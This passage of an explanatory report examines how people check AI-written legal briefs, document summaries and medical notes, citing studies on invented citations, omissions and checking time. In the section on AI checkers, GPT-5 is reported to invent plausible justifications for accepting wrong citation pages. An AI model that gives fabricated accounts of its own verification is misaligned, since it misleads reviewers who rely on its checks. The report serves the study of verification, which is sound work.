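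The last question, whether the case supports the sentence, takes the most reading. The court in the casino case held that warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading, but it also wrote that a vague, general disclaimer is usually not enough. The brief leaves out this condition and so claims more than the case supports. A checker who stopped after confirming the name and number would have approved a sentence with the wrong page, a misattributed quotation and an overstated rule.

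A source can also correctly state a rule that doesn't apply to the client. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. An AI answer might say yes and cite the rule that sets a 30-day deadline. The rule is real, current and on the right subject, but the deadline is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. To spot the error, the checker has to know who the parties are and that the exception exists.

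### Access to court decisions

US court decisions are public, but no free service has all of them. Liu and colleagues note that PACER, the federal courts' record system, charges by the page, and that commercial providers routinely bill up to $100 per query. Checking 40 citations with one query each could therefore cost $4,000. A firm with a flat-rate subscription pays nothing extra for each lookup, so the per-query price matters most to people who rarely need a database.

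Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence. One, a private lawyer who takes public defence cases, could not afford Westlaw and relied on the free database that comes with Washington State Bar membership. People who represent themselves often have even less access to legal databases.

Free databases can often show that a case exists, but they are much less useful for the other steps. CourtListener doesn't show whether a decision is still good law, and it sometimes lacks the official page numbers, which originate with commercial publishers. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of recent court decisions. An Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but a US court could not reasonably assume that checking is that simple.

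### How many citations are invented

Liu and colleagues asked eight ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, to write legal documents from the same 92 prompts. They had reconstructed the prompts from real filings that contained AI errors. The models produced over 8,000 case citations, and the researchers looked up all of them in CourtListener and Westlaw. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases.

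The rate fell from about 25 percent for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23 percent for a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, but had risen to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. All eight models were the default in the free version of ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to paid legal tools or to this year's models. The true share of faulty citations was probably higher, because the researchers did not check for wrong pages, false quotations or unsupported statements.

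At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with 40 citations would contain on average

$$40 \times 0.0657 \approx 2.6$$

invented or mismatched citations. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0657)^{40} \approx 0.93.$$

Even at the lowest rate, 1.23 percent, the chance is 39 percent. Real errors probably cluster, since a model may invent several cases in an area of law with little training data and none in an area with plenty. The average would still be 2.6, but more briefs would have no such errors and the rest would have more.

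Output from newer models also takes more work to check, because it contains more citations per document and the cases are less familiar. A lawyer may recognise a landmark case from memory but has to look up an obscure one. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times, while for one GPT-4o model, half had been cited more than 105 times.

Invented cases are only some of the AI errors that reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports figures from a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis. By 19 October 2026, it listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42 percent), someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. The database includes only errors that a court has noticed, and it probably misses a larger share of these unsupported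 statements than of invented cases, because finding them requires reading the cited authority.

According to *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (2025), a California employment case, the lawyer opposing a motion checked all 24 cases it cited and questioned 18. Two of the 18 did not exist, and checking only for existence would have found just those two. In the lawyer's view, 12 of the 18 did not support the statements they were cited for. The motion's author admitted mistakes with 14.

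### What AI checkers find and miss

Liu and colleagues also built LePhantomCite, a test of AI systems that check citations. The researchers took 1,000 of its 1,300 short passages from the older appeal briefs and inserted errors into 500 of them. The other 300 are statements by AI models about what a case decided, which the researchers checked against Westlaw. About a quarter of the test's 4,499 citations contain an error.

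The AI checkers could look up citations in CourtListener, open the decisions and search the web. The table shows results for three of the checkers. Recall is the share of errors that a checker found. Precision is the share of its flags that pointed to a real error.

| | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall: case does not exist | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Recall: name and number don't match | 100% | 84% | 100% |
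| Recall: wrong page | 53% | 4% | 19% |
| Recall: altered quotation | 95% | 72% | 79% |
| Recall: misstated content | 83% | 66% | 60% |
| **Recall: all errors** | **84%** | **63%** | **67%** |
| **Precision: all flags** | **41%** | **76%** | **17%** |

The checkers didn't label their flags by type of error, so precision can only be calculated for all flags together. For every 100 errors in the passages, GPT-5 found 84 and raised about 120 false alarms. Claude Code found 63 and raised about 20. A lawyer who wants to miss as few errors as possible would prefer GPT-5, but would have to recheck many sound citations. In a brief with fewer errors than the test passages, a larger share of the flags would be false alarms.

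The perfect scores for nonexistent cases may overstate how well the checkers detect them. The researchers made up these citations using law report series that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". The invented cases in the Ninth Circuit brief had numbers from real series, which makes them look more plausible. The checkers also worked on short passages with a median of two citations, yet GPT-5 took 15 steps on average. It reached its limit of 30 steps on 30 percent of the passages, sometimes after repeating the same search. The longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected has over 1,000 citations.

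Gaps in the free database caused some of the false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 percent of them as errors, while GPT-5 flagged 25 percent and confirmed 40 of the citations through other sources.

A citation to the wrong page is also harder to detect when the retrieved decision has no page numbers. About a fifth of the decisions that the AI checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about an earlier version of the test, Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results on page numbers to this lack of access rather than to the models' abilities.

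Verma's results suggest that access to the cited text is only part of the problem. Verma gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page. They caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors when Verma had replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, but when Verma had changed only the page number, they caught 37 to 61 percent in court opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. In the casino example, GPT-5 received the page about competition in Atlantic City and accepted the citation, quoting a sentence about context that does not appear on the page. GPT-5 invented similar justifications for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, and these could easily persuade a busy reviewer.

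Telling the models to look for the quoted words and for support on the page itself helped them catch wrong pages but also increased false alarms. On court opinions, GPT-5 caught 69 percent of the wrong pages, up from 56 percent, and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the valid citations, up from 12 percent. Some of the citations it appeared to miss may be valid, because a neighbouring page can happen to support the same statement. Legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the expected answer 84 to 88 percent of the time.

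Neither test covers the question of whether a decision is still good law.

### When no available case fits

Demir's study helps explain how real cases end up attached to statements they don't support. It uses the 5,314 test passages from CaseHOLD, a dataset built from court opinions. Each passage cites a case but leaves out the short description of the case's holding, which the model has to choose from five options. In 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct option with a similar holding from another case. Every passage also had a sixth option, "none of these".

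When no holding was correct, six generative language models still picked one 38 to 86 percent of the time. Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding 30 percent of the time when none was correct. But it also answered "none of these" for 26 percent of the passages that had a correct option, compared with less than 8 percent for every generative model.

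The models did not have the cited decisions, so the study doesn't measure how well they would check a citation against its source. The test is closer to a situation where a research tool fails to find the right case and the model has to decide whether any of the results is good enough. The generative models also ran at low reasoning settings.

Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding for 18.4 percent of the passages. Demir reduced this to 9.4 percent by accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed. The share of passages sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent, or about one extra review for each wrong citation avoided. Demir is not aware of any measurements that compare the consequences of the two mistakes, but a review takes minutes and a wrong citation can lead to a fine of thousands of dollars.

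### How long the checks take

None of these studies timed people checking citations. Court records include some figures for hours, but these usually combine checking with other work. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California wrote that it and its staff had "spent hours checking the cites" in one lawyer's briefs, but did not say how many hours.

*Williams v. Honl* provides more precise figures. The faulty brief cited nine cases, six of them for quotations that didn't exist or for rules that the cases could not plausibly support. The opposing lawyer and her assistant billed about 23 hours, and the court awarded $8,044.25 in fees. About 3.5 of those hours went into responding to the court's order and to a request to file a new brief. The rest comes to a little over two hours per cited case, but that includes drafting the whole reply, so the checking itself took at most that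 long and probably far less.

More fee awards could provide better figures if lawyers separately recorded the time they spent checking citations. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes courts that awarded fees for identifying fabricated citations. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the court refused fees because the lawyers had not shown any hours spent on the fabrications.

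Courts can also skip the slowest part of the check, which is counting false statements of law. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, quotes an Oregon decision about a brief with 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations. At the court's usual rates of $500 per citation and $1,000 per quotation, the fine would have been $16,500, but the court reduced it to $10,000. The court also usually fines $1,000 for each false statement of law, but it did not count these because it had already decided to cap the fine.

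Taranukhin and Shwartz roughly estimate from a small pilot that experts would need 125 to 250 hours to review a test set of 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of a legal claim and its source, or 2.5 to 10 minutes per pair. They assume a narrow area of law with the sources already at hand, and warn that hard questions could take longer.

The table applies a figure from that range to a brief with 40 citations. All the minutes are illustrative.

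| Check | Minutes per citation | Minutes for 40 citations |
|---|---|---|
| Existence, name and number | 1 | 40 |
| Whether it is still good law | 2 | 80 |
| Page and quotation | 2 | 80 |
| Support for the statement | 5 | 200 |
| **Total** | **10** | **400** |

The full check takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If a lawyer would need 20 hours to research and write the brief, the checking ratio is 0.33. Confirming only that the cases exist and match their numbers takes 40 minutes, a tenth of the total. Neither time includes searching for important cases the brief leaves out.

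Checking a random sample of citations isn't enough for a court filing, though it would be quicker. In *Williams v. Honl*, the court ordered that if the same lawyer filed the replacement brief, she had to certify that she had read every source it cited. The court also wrote that generating a brief with AI and then "simply cite-checking" it bears no resemblance to competent legal practice.

The law professor Michael Dorf doubts that this way of working saves much time. In *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (Dorf on Law), he describes asking Claude about a technical point of state immunity from lawsuits. Claude disagreed with his view and cited five cases. Dorf recognised two of them, read all five and found that none supported the answer. Lawyers check their own briefs too, but they have already read the cases and seldom get a holding wrong. With an AI draft, they still have to do most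 of that reading, and they may have to start again if the cases don't support the argument. Dorf gives no measured times, and he did find the right authority on the same question using other AI tools.

Opposing lawyers and court staff may each have to check the same brief's citations again. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court fined the lawyer $10,000 but refused to award fees to the other side, which had apparently not noticed the fabrications until the court raised them, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) law library reports. The government's lawyers in the Ninth Circuit case had not pointed out the false citations either. Opposing lawyers therefore have a reason to check every citation they receive.

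## Checking summaries of long documents against their sources

A summary of one document is easier to check than a legal brief in one respect, because the checker usually has the only source needed, whereas a brief may rest on dozens of decisions, some behind a paywall. But the document may run to hundreds of pages, and many summaries give no page numbers.

A summary needs two checks. In the support check, the checker splits the summary into claims and looks for the source passage behind each one. If every claim has support, the summary is faithful. In the omission check, the checker reads the source for anything important that the summary leaves out. A faithful summary can still fail this second check, as the lease summary described earlier did.

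### A worked example

Suppose a library's report on a trial of Sunday opening consists of six sentences:

1. The library opened on Sundays for six months, from March to August.
2. Visits rose 18 percent compared with the same months last year.
3. The library in the next town closed for repairs in March, and its members came to us until September.
4. The trial cost $41,000, against a budget of $35,000.
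5. Staff had no problems with security.
6. The fire service will not allow Sunday opening next year unless the building gets a second exit.

An AI system summarises the report for councillors who must decide whether to continue the trial: "The library opened on Sundays for six months. Visits rose 18 percent, and the trial stayed within its budget."

| Claim in the summary | Relevant sentences | Result |
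|---|---|---|
| The library opened on Sundays for six months | 1 | Supported |
| Visits rose 18 percent | 2 and 3 | True but misleading |
| The trial stayed within its budget | 4 | Contradicted |
| None | 6 | Important omission |

Searching the report for "budget" finds sentence 4, which shows that the trial went $6,000 over budget. The claim about visits is harder to judge. It matches sentence 2 almost word for word, so a checker who stops there will accept it. Sentence 3 suggests that much of the increase came from the other library's closure, but a search for "visits" or "18 percent" would miss that sentence, and in a real report it might be 40 pages away.

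Nothing in the summary points the checker to sentence 6. To notice that the second exit is missing, the checker has to read that far or know to ask about fire safety. Sentence 5 is missing too. Councillors can probably decide without it, but someone choosing a security contractor might need it, so the checker has to know what the summary is for.

### The time each check takes

The time for the support check depends on the number of claims $n$, the time $f$ to find each passage and the time $c$ to compare it with the claim. The omission check depends on the number of pages $P$ in the source and the reading time $r$ per page:

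$$T_{\text{support}} = n(f + c), \qquad T_{\text{omission}} = P\,r.$$

For a 20-claim summary of an 80-page report, the support check takes an hour if each passage takes two minutes to find and one to compare. The omission check requires reading the whole report, which takes 160 minutes at two minutes a page. Writing the summary from scratch would take the same 160 minutes of reading plus perhaps an hour of writing. The checking ratio is therefore 0.27 for the support check alone and 1 for both checks together.

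Doing both checks together saves some time because someone who has just read the report can find passages faster. If finding a passage then takes 30 seconds, the total falls to 190 minutes and the ratio to 0.86. The full check still takes half an hour longer than reading the report, so it makes sense mainly when many people will rely on the summary. If 30 councillors read the summary instead of the report, one check of about three hours replaces 80 hours of reading.

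A shorter summary saves time only on checking that the source supports its claims, and it tends to leave out more. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), people rated GPT-5's summaries 4.48 for completeness but only 3.17 for conciseness. They rated summaries from a method called E2A 4.42 for conciseness but only 2.77 for completeness.

### Checking summaries of whole books

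Reading a very long document can by itself make a careful check of its summary too expensive. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, avoided this cost by hiring 14 people to check AI summaries of books they had already read for pleasure. The 26 books, mostly recent and nearly all novels, averaged around 90,000 words.

Five models from early 2024 summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, or about 24 per summary. The readers marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify. They also explained each choice and, where possible, quoted evidence from the book, which they could search by keyword.

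Checking all five summaries of a book took about 11 hours and cost $200, or 2.2 hours and $40 per summary. This works out to five and a half minutes per claim, including the time to write explanations. Someone who hadn't read the book would need another six hours to read it at 250 words a minute. That would raise the time for checking a single summary to 8.3 hours, but the total for all five would rise only from 11 to 17 hours.

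For two of the books, a second reader checked 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91.3 percent. Most claims were correct, so the two would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for this, was 0.62, which implies chance agreement of about 77 percent. Readers who saw the same claim again in a later summary gave it the same label as before in all 46 cases that Kim and colleagues examined.

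Half of the unfaithful claims took indirect reasoning to refute. One summary of the novel *Yellowface* described a dead writer's mother confronting the woman who sold the writer's manuscript. The reader rejected the claim because the confrontation never happens, but no single passage shows this, and someone new to the book would have to read all of it to be sure. Claims about themes were hard to support with quotations. One reader could tell immediately whether a claim about "the scars of colonialism" was true, but struggled to find a passage that proved it.

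In their comments on each summary as a whole, the readers also complained of omissions in 52 percent of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus, the best model on this measure, and in 85 percent of those by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The true shares may be higher, because the readers did not list every omission. Claude 3 Opus overemphasised the ending at the expense of the beginning in at least a fifth of its summaries. A checker who has time for only part of a document would therefore do better not to start with the last chapters, at least with a model that has this tendency.

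### Errors per claim and errors per summary

Claude 3 Opus was also the most accurate model in the study, with 91 percent of its claims faithful. Yet only four of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout, and none of the four was by Claude 3 Opus. (A footnote in the paper gives the total as five.)

These figures are compatible because one bad claim makes a summary unfaithful. The table shows the share of summaries that would contain at least one error if errors were independent. The calculation is the same as for invented citations in a brief.

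| Error rate per claim | 5 claims | 25 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 12% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 40% | 87% |
| 9% | 38% | 91% | Over 99% |

What counts as an error matters as much as length. Readers marked 2.1 percent of Claude 3 Opus's claims as unfaithful and another 6.7 percent as partly supported. With about 23 claims per summary, the calculation predicts that 62 percent of its summaries would contain no claims marked unfaithful, but only 11 percent would also contain no partly supported claims.

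Real errors often cluster. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested 40 answers to questions about a set of documents. Gemini and ChatGPT both hallucinated in 40 percent of their answers, but Gemini's faulty answers contained four hallucinations on average and ChatGPT's only 1.5. Gemini therefore made more than twice as many errors per answer overall. If its errors had been spread at random across its answers, about 80 percent of them would have contained at least one. The sample is tiny, with ten answers from Gemini and 15 from ChatGPT, but it shows why nobody can reliably work out the number of errors per answer from the share of answers with errors, or the reverse. A checker who finds one error in a summary therefore has good reason to look harder at the rest of it.

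The rate per summary also depends on how people check. Many studies ask for a single verdict on the whole summary, and Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people approve a summary if most of it is right. They had five AI models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries that already had human verdicts. A summary with two faithful sentences out of three scores 0 under a strict rule, which requires every sentence to be faithful, and 0.67 under averaging. The human verdicts correlated better with the average than with the strict score for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

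Zhang and colleagues then looked at summaries that people had approved but in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. These made up 2 to 40 percent of the approved summaries, depending on the collection. A person reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A reader asked whether a whole summary is accurate can therefore easily approve one that isn't, so judging each sentence separately is safer. A reader can still miss an error in a sentence that contains several claims.

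### Accuracy of newer models

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, publishes a leaderboard showing the share of each model's summaries that its detector flags for hallucinations. In late 2025 it moved to a harder set of over 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). The detector flagged 13.6 percent of the summaries by Gemini 3 Pro and more than 10 percent of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The small model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3 percent. Rates were generally higher for longer articles.

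These rates look far better than the results for books, where at least 96 percent of summaries had a problem. Newer models and shorter sources probably explain part of the difference. The method also matters, because Vectara's detector gives each summary one score, while the readers in *FABLES* judged every claim. If a summary has 20 claims and errors are independent, a rate of 10 percent per summary corresponds to about 0.5 percent per claim. The detector also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper by Vectara's own researchers, acknowledges that automatic methods still have difficulty identifying hallucinations accurately.

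*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five more recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources included very long Chinese literary texts, European laws and videos of academic talks. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written it, and their agreement score was at least 0.7.

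Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 for informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower for coherence. Smooth writing is therefore poor evidence that a summary is accurate or complete. The ratings don't measure how many claims were wrong or important facts were missing, so they can't replace a count like the one for books.

The same study found that AI summaries follow the order of the source more closely than human ones do. This should make the support check a little faster, since the source passage for each claim will probably come after the passage for the previous claim.

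It also shows that a claim the source doesn't support can still be true. On a collection of popular science summaries, human writers did worse than the models when summaries were checked only against the source. They did better once the check also used outside knowledge, because they had added background to explain technical terms. A checker should decide beforehand whether a summary may include such additions. If so, each addition needs to be checked against a second reference.

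*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) tested older models on whole books and found notably more errors in summary sentences unrelated to any key fact than in those related to one. A reader who checks only the main points would miss many of these errors, though they may do less harm.

### Tools that help with each check

Links from a summary to its source make passages faster to find. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024), in *Traceable Text*, asked 20 people questions about documents with AI summaries. When a summary contained an error that affected the answer, 12.5 percent of answers were right without links and 70 percent with them. But an AI model made the links, and experts found only 129 of 159 completely correct.

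Finding the passage is only part of the work. In the same project, experts took 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct a 150-word summary of a 300-word source, along with its links. Reading 300 words takes little more than a minute, so most of that time must have gone into comparing, judging and correcting.

A link can also lead to too little text. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a program that deletes sentences from a document as long as an AI model still gives the same answer to a question. This leaves a short passage that a person can check quickly. If the question is how much library visits rose, the program could keep only sentence 2 and delete the explanation in sentence 3. A checker should therefore read the text around the linked passage and, for an important claim, search for other explanations.

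A list of the facts a summary should contain is the most useful aid for finding omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for lawyers built around such a list. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before trial, and the nine transcripts in the prototype average about 3,760 lines. An AI model extracts key facts from the transcript with page and line numbers, then marks each fact as present, partly present or missing in the summary. The lawyer can click on a missing fact, read the testimony and decide whether to add the fact to the summary.

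The prototype also checks the summary's citations. In one example, the summary values a life insurance policy at $10 million, but the cited lines give the amount without mentioning life insurance. The prototype marks the citation as accurate but insufficient, and the lawyer has to find out what the $10 million was for.

Farzi and colleagues present the prototype as a demonstration and give no figures for time saved or errors caught. The prototype's main weakness is that an AI model also writes the list of facts. If the model overlooks an important admission on page 90, the lawyer will see no gap in the summary. Checking random pages, as suggested for the bus report, would give some idea of how often this happens.

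*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests for omissions in a different way, by changing one fact in the source and measuring how much this lowers the probability that an AI model assigns to the summary. If someone changed the library's cost from $41,000 to $60,000, a summary that mentions the cost should become less likely, while one that omits it should hardly be affected. Given one summary of each kind, the method correctly identified which was which 76 to 83 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the best alternative tested. After an adjustment for sensitivity to wording, this fell to between 59 and 62 percent. Someone also has to name the fact to test, so the method doesn't replace reading the source to find out what matters.

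### Choosing where to start

Checking a summary's statements against the source is enough for someone who wants to use only a few of them. A journalist who takes one figure from a summary can check that figure and its context, and ignore what the summary leaves out. This check is also a sensible first step when the summary may be bad, for the same reason that quick checks come first with code.

Someone who will base a decision on the summary also needs to check it for omissions. This works best if the checker lists the important points while reading the source, before opening the summary, because a fluent summary can influence what the checker considers important. The same list can be used to check other summaries of the document. If there is no time to read the whole source, the checker can search it for information that would change the decision, such as deadlines, costs, exceptions and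 objections. In the library report, a search for "unless" would have found the fire service's condition.

People who already know the document can do much of this checking from memory. Someone who attended a meeting will often notice at once that its summary leaves out the main decision, and a doctor may notice a gap in the summary of a long-standing patient's record. They still have to look up exact figures and wording, and they may overlook an omission because they fill it in without thinking. Checking takes the most work for a reader who turned to the summary because the document was unfamiliar. If the summary draws on many sources, that reader must also check whether it left out whole documents.

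The British Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a trial of a tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. Specialists checked every summary before decision-makers saw it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. With the remaining summaries, decision-makers reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32 percent. These figures come from the participants' own logs and don't include the time specialists spent checking. Some users saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript the information came from.

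The tool went into regular use in April 2026. The Home Office minister Norris (2026) wrote in *Asylum*, an answer to a parliamentary question, that decision-makers still have to read all the evidence before they decide a claim. The summary can help them find their way around a case, but it does not replace reading the transcript.

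## Checking summaries of medical records

A summary of a hospital record is harder to check than a summary of a single report or transcript. The record contains notes by many doctors and nurses, test results, scan reports and medication lists, and these may contradict each other. About 80 percent of it is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, so a program can't look up most of it in a table. Some important facts come up only in conversation at the bedside, and nobody writes them down.

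AI systems write two common kinds of medical summary. A discharge summary is for the patient's next doctor and covers what happened in hospital and what should happen next. The AI writes it from the notes of the stay. A visit note records one consultation, and an AI scribe drafts it from the conversation between clinician and patient. A clinician is supposed to review either draft before it enters the record.

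### A record that contradicts itself

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, spends five days in hospital with pneumonia. Her admission note gives the dose as 5 mg. On day three a doctor lowers it to 3 mg because her antibiotic strengthens warfarin's effect. Another doctor copies the medication list from the admission note into the notes for days four and five. She goes home still taking the antibiotic, with an AI summary that lists warfarin at 5 mg. The summary agrees with three notes and disagrees with one, but it is wrong, and she could bleed at that dose. The checker has to find the last deliberate decision about the dose, because counting the notes that match the summary would miss the error.

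Her daughter also told a nurse that penicillin once gave her mother a rash, but the nurse didn't record it. The summary lists no known allergies, which matches the record, so nobody can find this error by reading the record. Finally, a chest scan showed a small lump in her lung, and the radiologist recommended another scan in three months. The summary leaves this out, which could delay a cancer diagnosis by a year.

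Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriFact* that real records contain mistakes from misdiagnosis, miscommunication and copying. A mistake can remain in older notes after someone has corrected it in a newer one.

### What the clinician checks

| Check | Compare the draft with | An error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The name, date of birth and record number on the chart | A correct note in the wrong patient's chart |
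| Medicines and doses | Current prescriptions and the latest note that changes one | The old warfarin dose |
| Allergies | The allergy list, the nurses' notes and the patient | "No known allergies" when the list is out of date |
| Diagnoses | The latest assessment and the tests behind it | A suspected illness that the draft presents as confirmed |
| Results | The laboratory and scan reports themselves | An early result that a later one corrected |
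| Follow-up | The plan in the last notes and any appointments | A repeat scan with no date |
| Omissions | The whole record, or the conversation | The lump in the lung |

A draft can also give the wrong cause for an event that did happen. Chung and colleagues show an AI summary in which a man needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the nurses' notes, he needed it for a procedure.

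Visit notes have an extra source of error because speech recognition must transcribe the conversation before a language model can turn it into a note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that transcribed the stomach medicine pantoprazole as the Dutch word for plant care, an error anyone would notice. After a patient talked about cancer treatment, the same scribe wrote in the cardiologist's note that chemotherapy should continue. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of dictated orthodontic records in which an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day became at least ten minutes. Errors like the last two are easier to miss because the sentence still makes sense.

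The clinician often has to check a visit note from memory. Some AI scribes keep no recording, and O'Kane and colleagues say automatic deletion of recordings is preferable where appropriate. The clinician's memory of the visit gets worse with every hour the draft waits for review. Even a recording is incomplete, since it won't contain an examination finding the doctor never said aloud.

### Errors per sentence and errors per note

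In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They tried 18 versions of the instructions and workflow on 25 transcripts each, which produced 450 notes. Two doctors checked each sentence of a note against its transcript and each sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

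A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it. A sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. Either error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences examined | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
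| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. This isn't clear from the two percentages because the transcripts were nearly four times as long as the notes.

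At a rate of 1.47 percent per sentence, the chance that a 40-sentence note contains at least one hallucination is

$$1-(1-0.0147)^{40}\approx 0.45.$$

For major hallucinations alone, at 0.65 percent per sentence, the chance of at least one is 23 percent. Both figures assume that every sentence is equally likely to contain an error and that errors are independent.

In practice, errors cluster in some notes. Biro (2025) reports 127 errors, most often omissions, in 44 draft notes from two commercial AI scribes. If those errors had fallen at random, about 94 percent of the notes would have contained at least one, but only 70 percent did. The true share of 40-sentence notes with a hallucination is therefore probably below 45 percent.

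The rate also depends heavily on how the AI system works. In one of the 18 versions, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This version produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. One of the best versions produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes. By the $3/n$ rule, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is still compatible with a major omission in about one note in eight.

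The model dates from 2023, the consultations were simulated, and the researchers were improving their own product. They also cite an earlier estimate that human-written notes average at least one error and four omissions, so a human note is not a perfect standard.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives a range of 1.47 to 61.6 percent for published hallucination rates in medical summaries. These rates are hard to interpret without their unit, since hallucinations in 1.47 percent of sentences can affect almost half of all notes. Checking notes against a list of facts they should contain gives worse results. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* cites a study in which AI scribes omitted or got wrong an average of 26.3 percent of the key clinical elements.

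### How often clinicians agree with each other

Chung and colleagues used AI-written and human-written summaries of 100 hospital stays from a public intensive care dataset. They split the summaries both into sentences and into shorter claims, which gave 13,290 statements. Three clinicians judged each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the patient's notes. The work took 1,618 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per judgement.

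One of the AI summaries contains 30 claims, so checking it at that pace would take 73 minutes. Stanford University (2026) says writing a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes, so checking the AI summary would take at least twice as long. But the comparison is unfair because a doctor who writes a discharge summary usually knows the patient already, while these clinicians had to search a stranger's record for every claim.

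The table shows how often two clinicians gave a statement the same label. The last column covers only the statements that at least one of the three clinicians marked as not supported.

| Statements | All | At least one "not supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims from AI summaries | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Sentences from AI summaries | 84.7% | 31.4% |
| Claims from human summaries | 73.3% | 33.2% |
| Sentences from human summaries | 66.6% | 32.1% |

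Agreement has to drop somewhat in the last column because that column leaves out every statement that all three clinicians accepted. When the clinicians split two to one, one pair out of three agrees, or 33 percent. Figures this close to 33 percent suggest that the three clinicians seldom all rejected the same statement, although they readily agreed on which statements were right.

Disagreement between reviewers limits what any check can establish. If one reviewer flags a statement and two others accept it, the flag may be wrong or the other two may have missed an error. Chung and colleagues settled such cases by majority vote and brought in extra physicians for the 478 statements on which all three labels differed. A hospital that assigns one reviewer to each summary has no such safeguard, so the error rate it finds will depend partly on who reviewed the summaries.

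The human summaries were harder to judge partly because their writers knew things that weren't in the dataset, such as notes from other wards and bedside conversations. A statement without support in the dataset can therefore be true, and deleting it could remove the only written record of what the patient said.

Chung and colleagues also built an AI checker, VeriFact. For each statement, it retrieves the most relevant facts from the record (up to 50 in the best version), and a language model compares them with the statement. On AI-written summaries, VeriFact's labels matched the clinicians' final verdict for up to 92.7 percent of sentences and 88.8 percent of claims. They suggest that VeriFact outperforms the average clinician, because two clinicians agreed with each other less often than VeriFact agreed with the final verdict.

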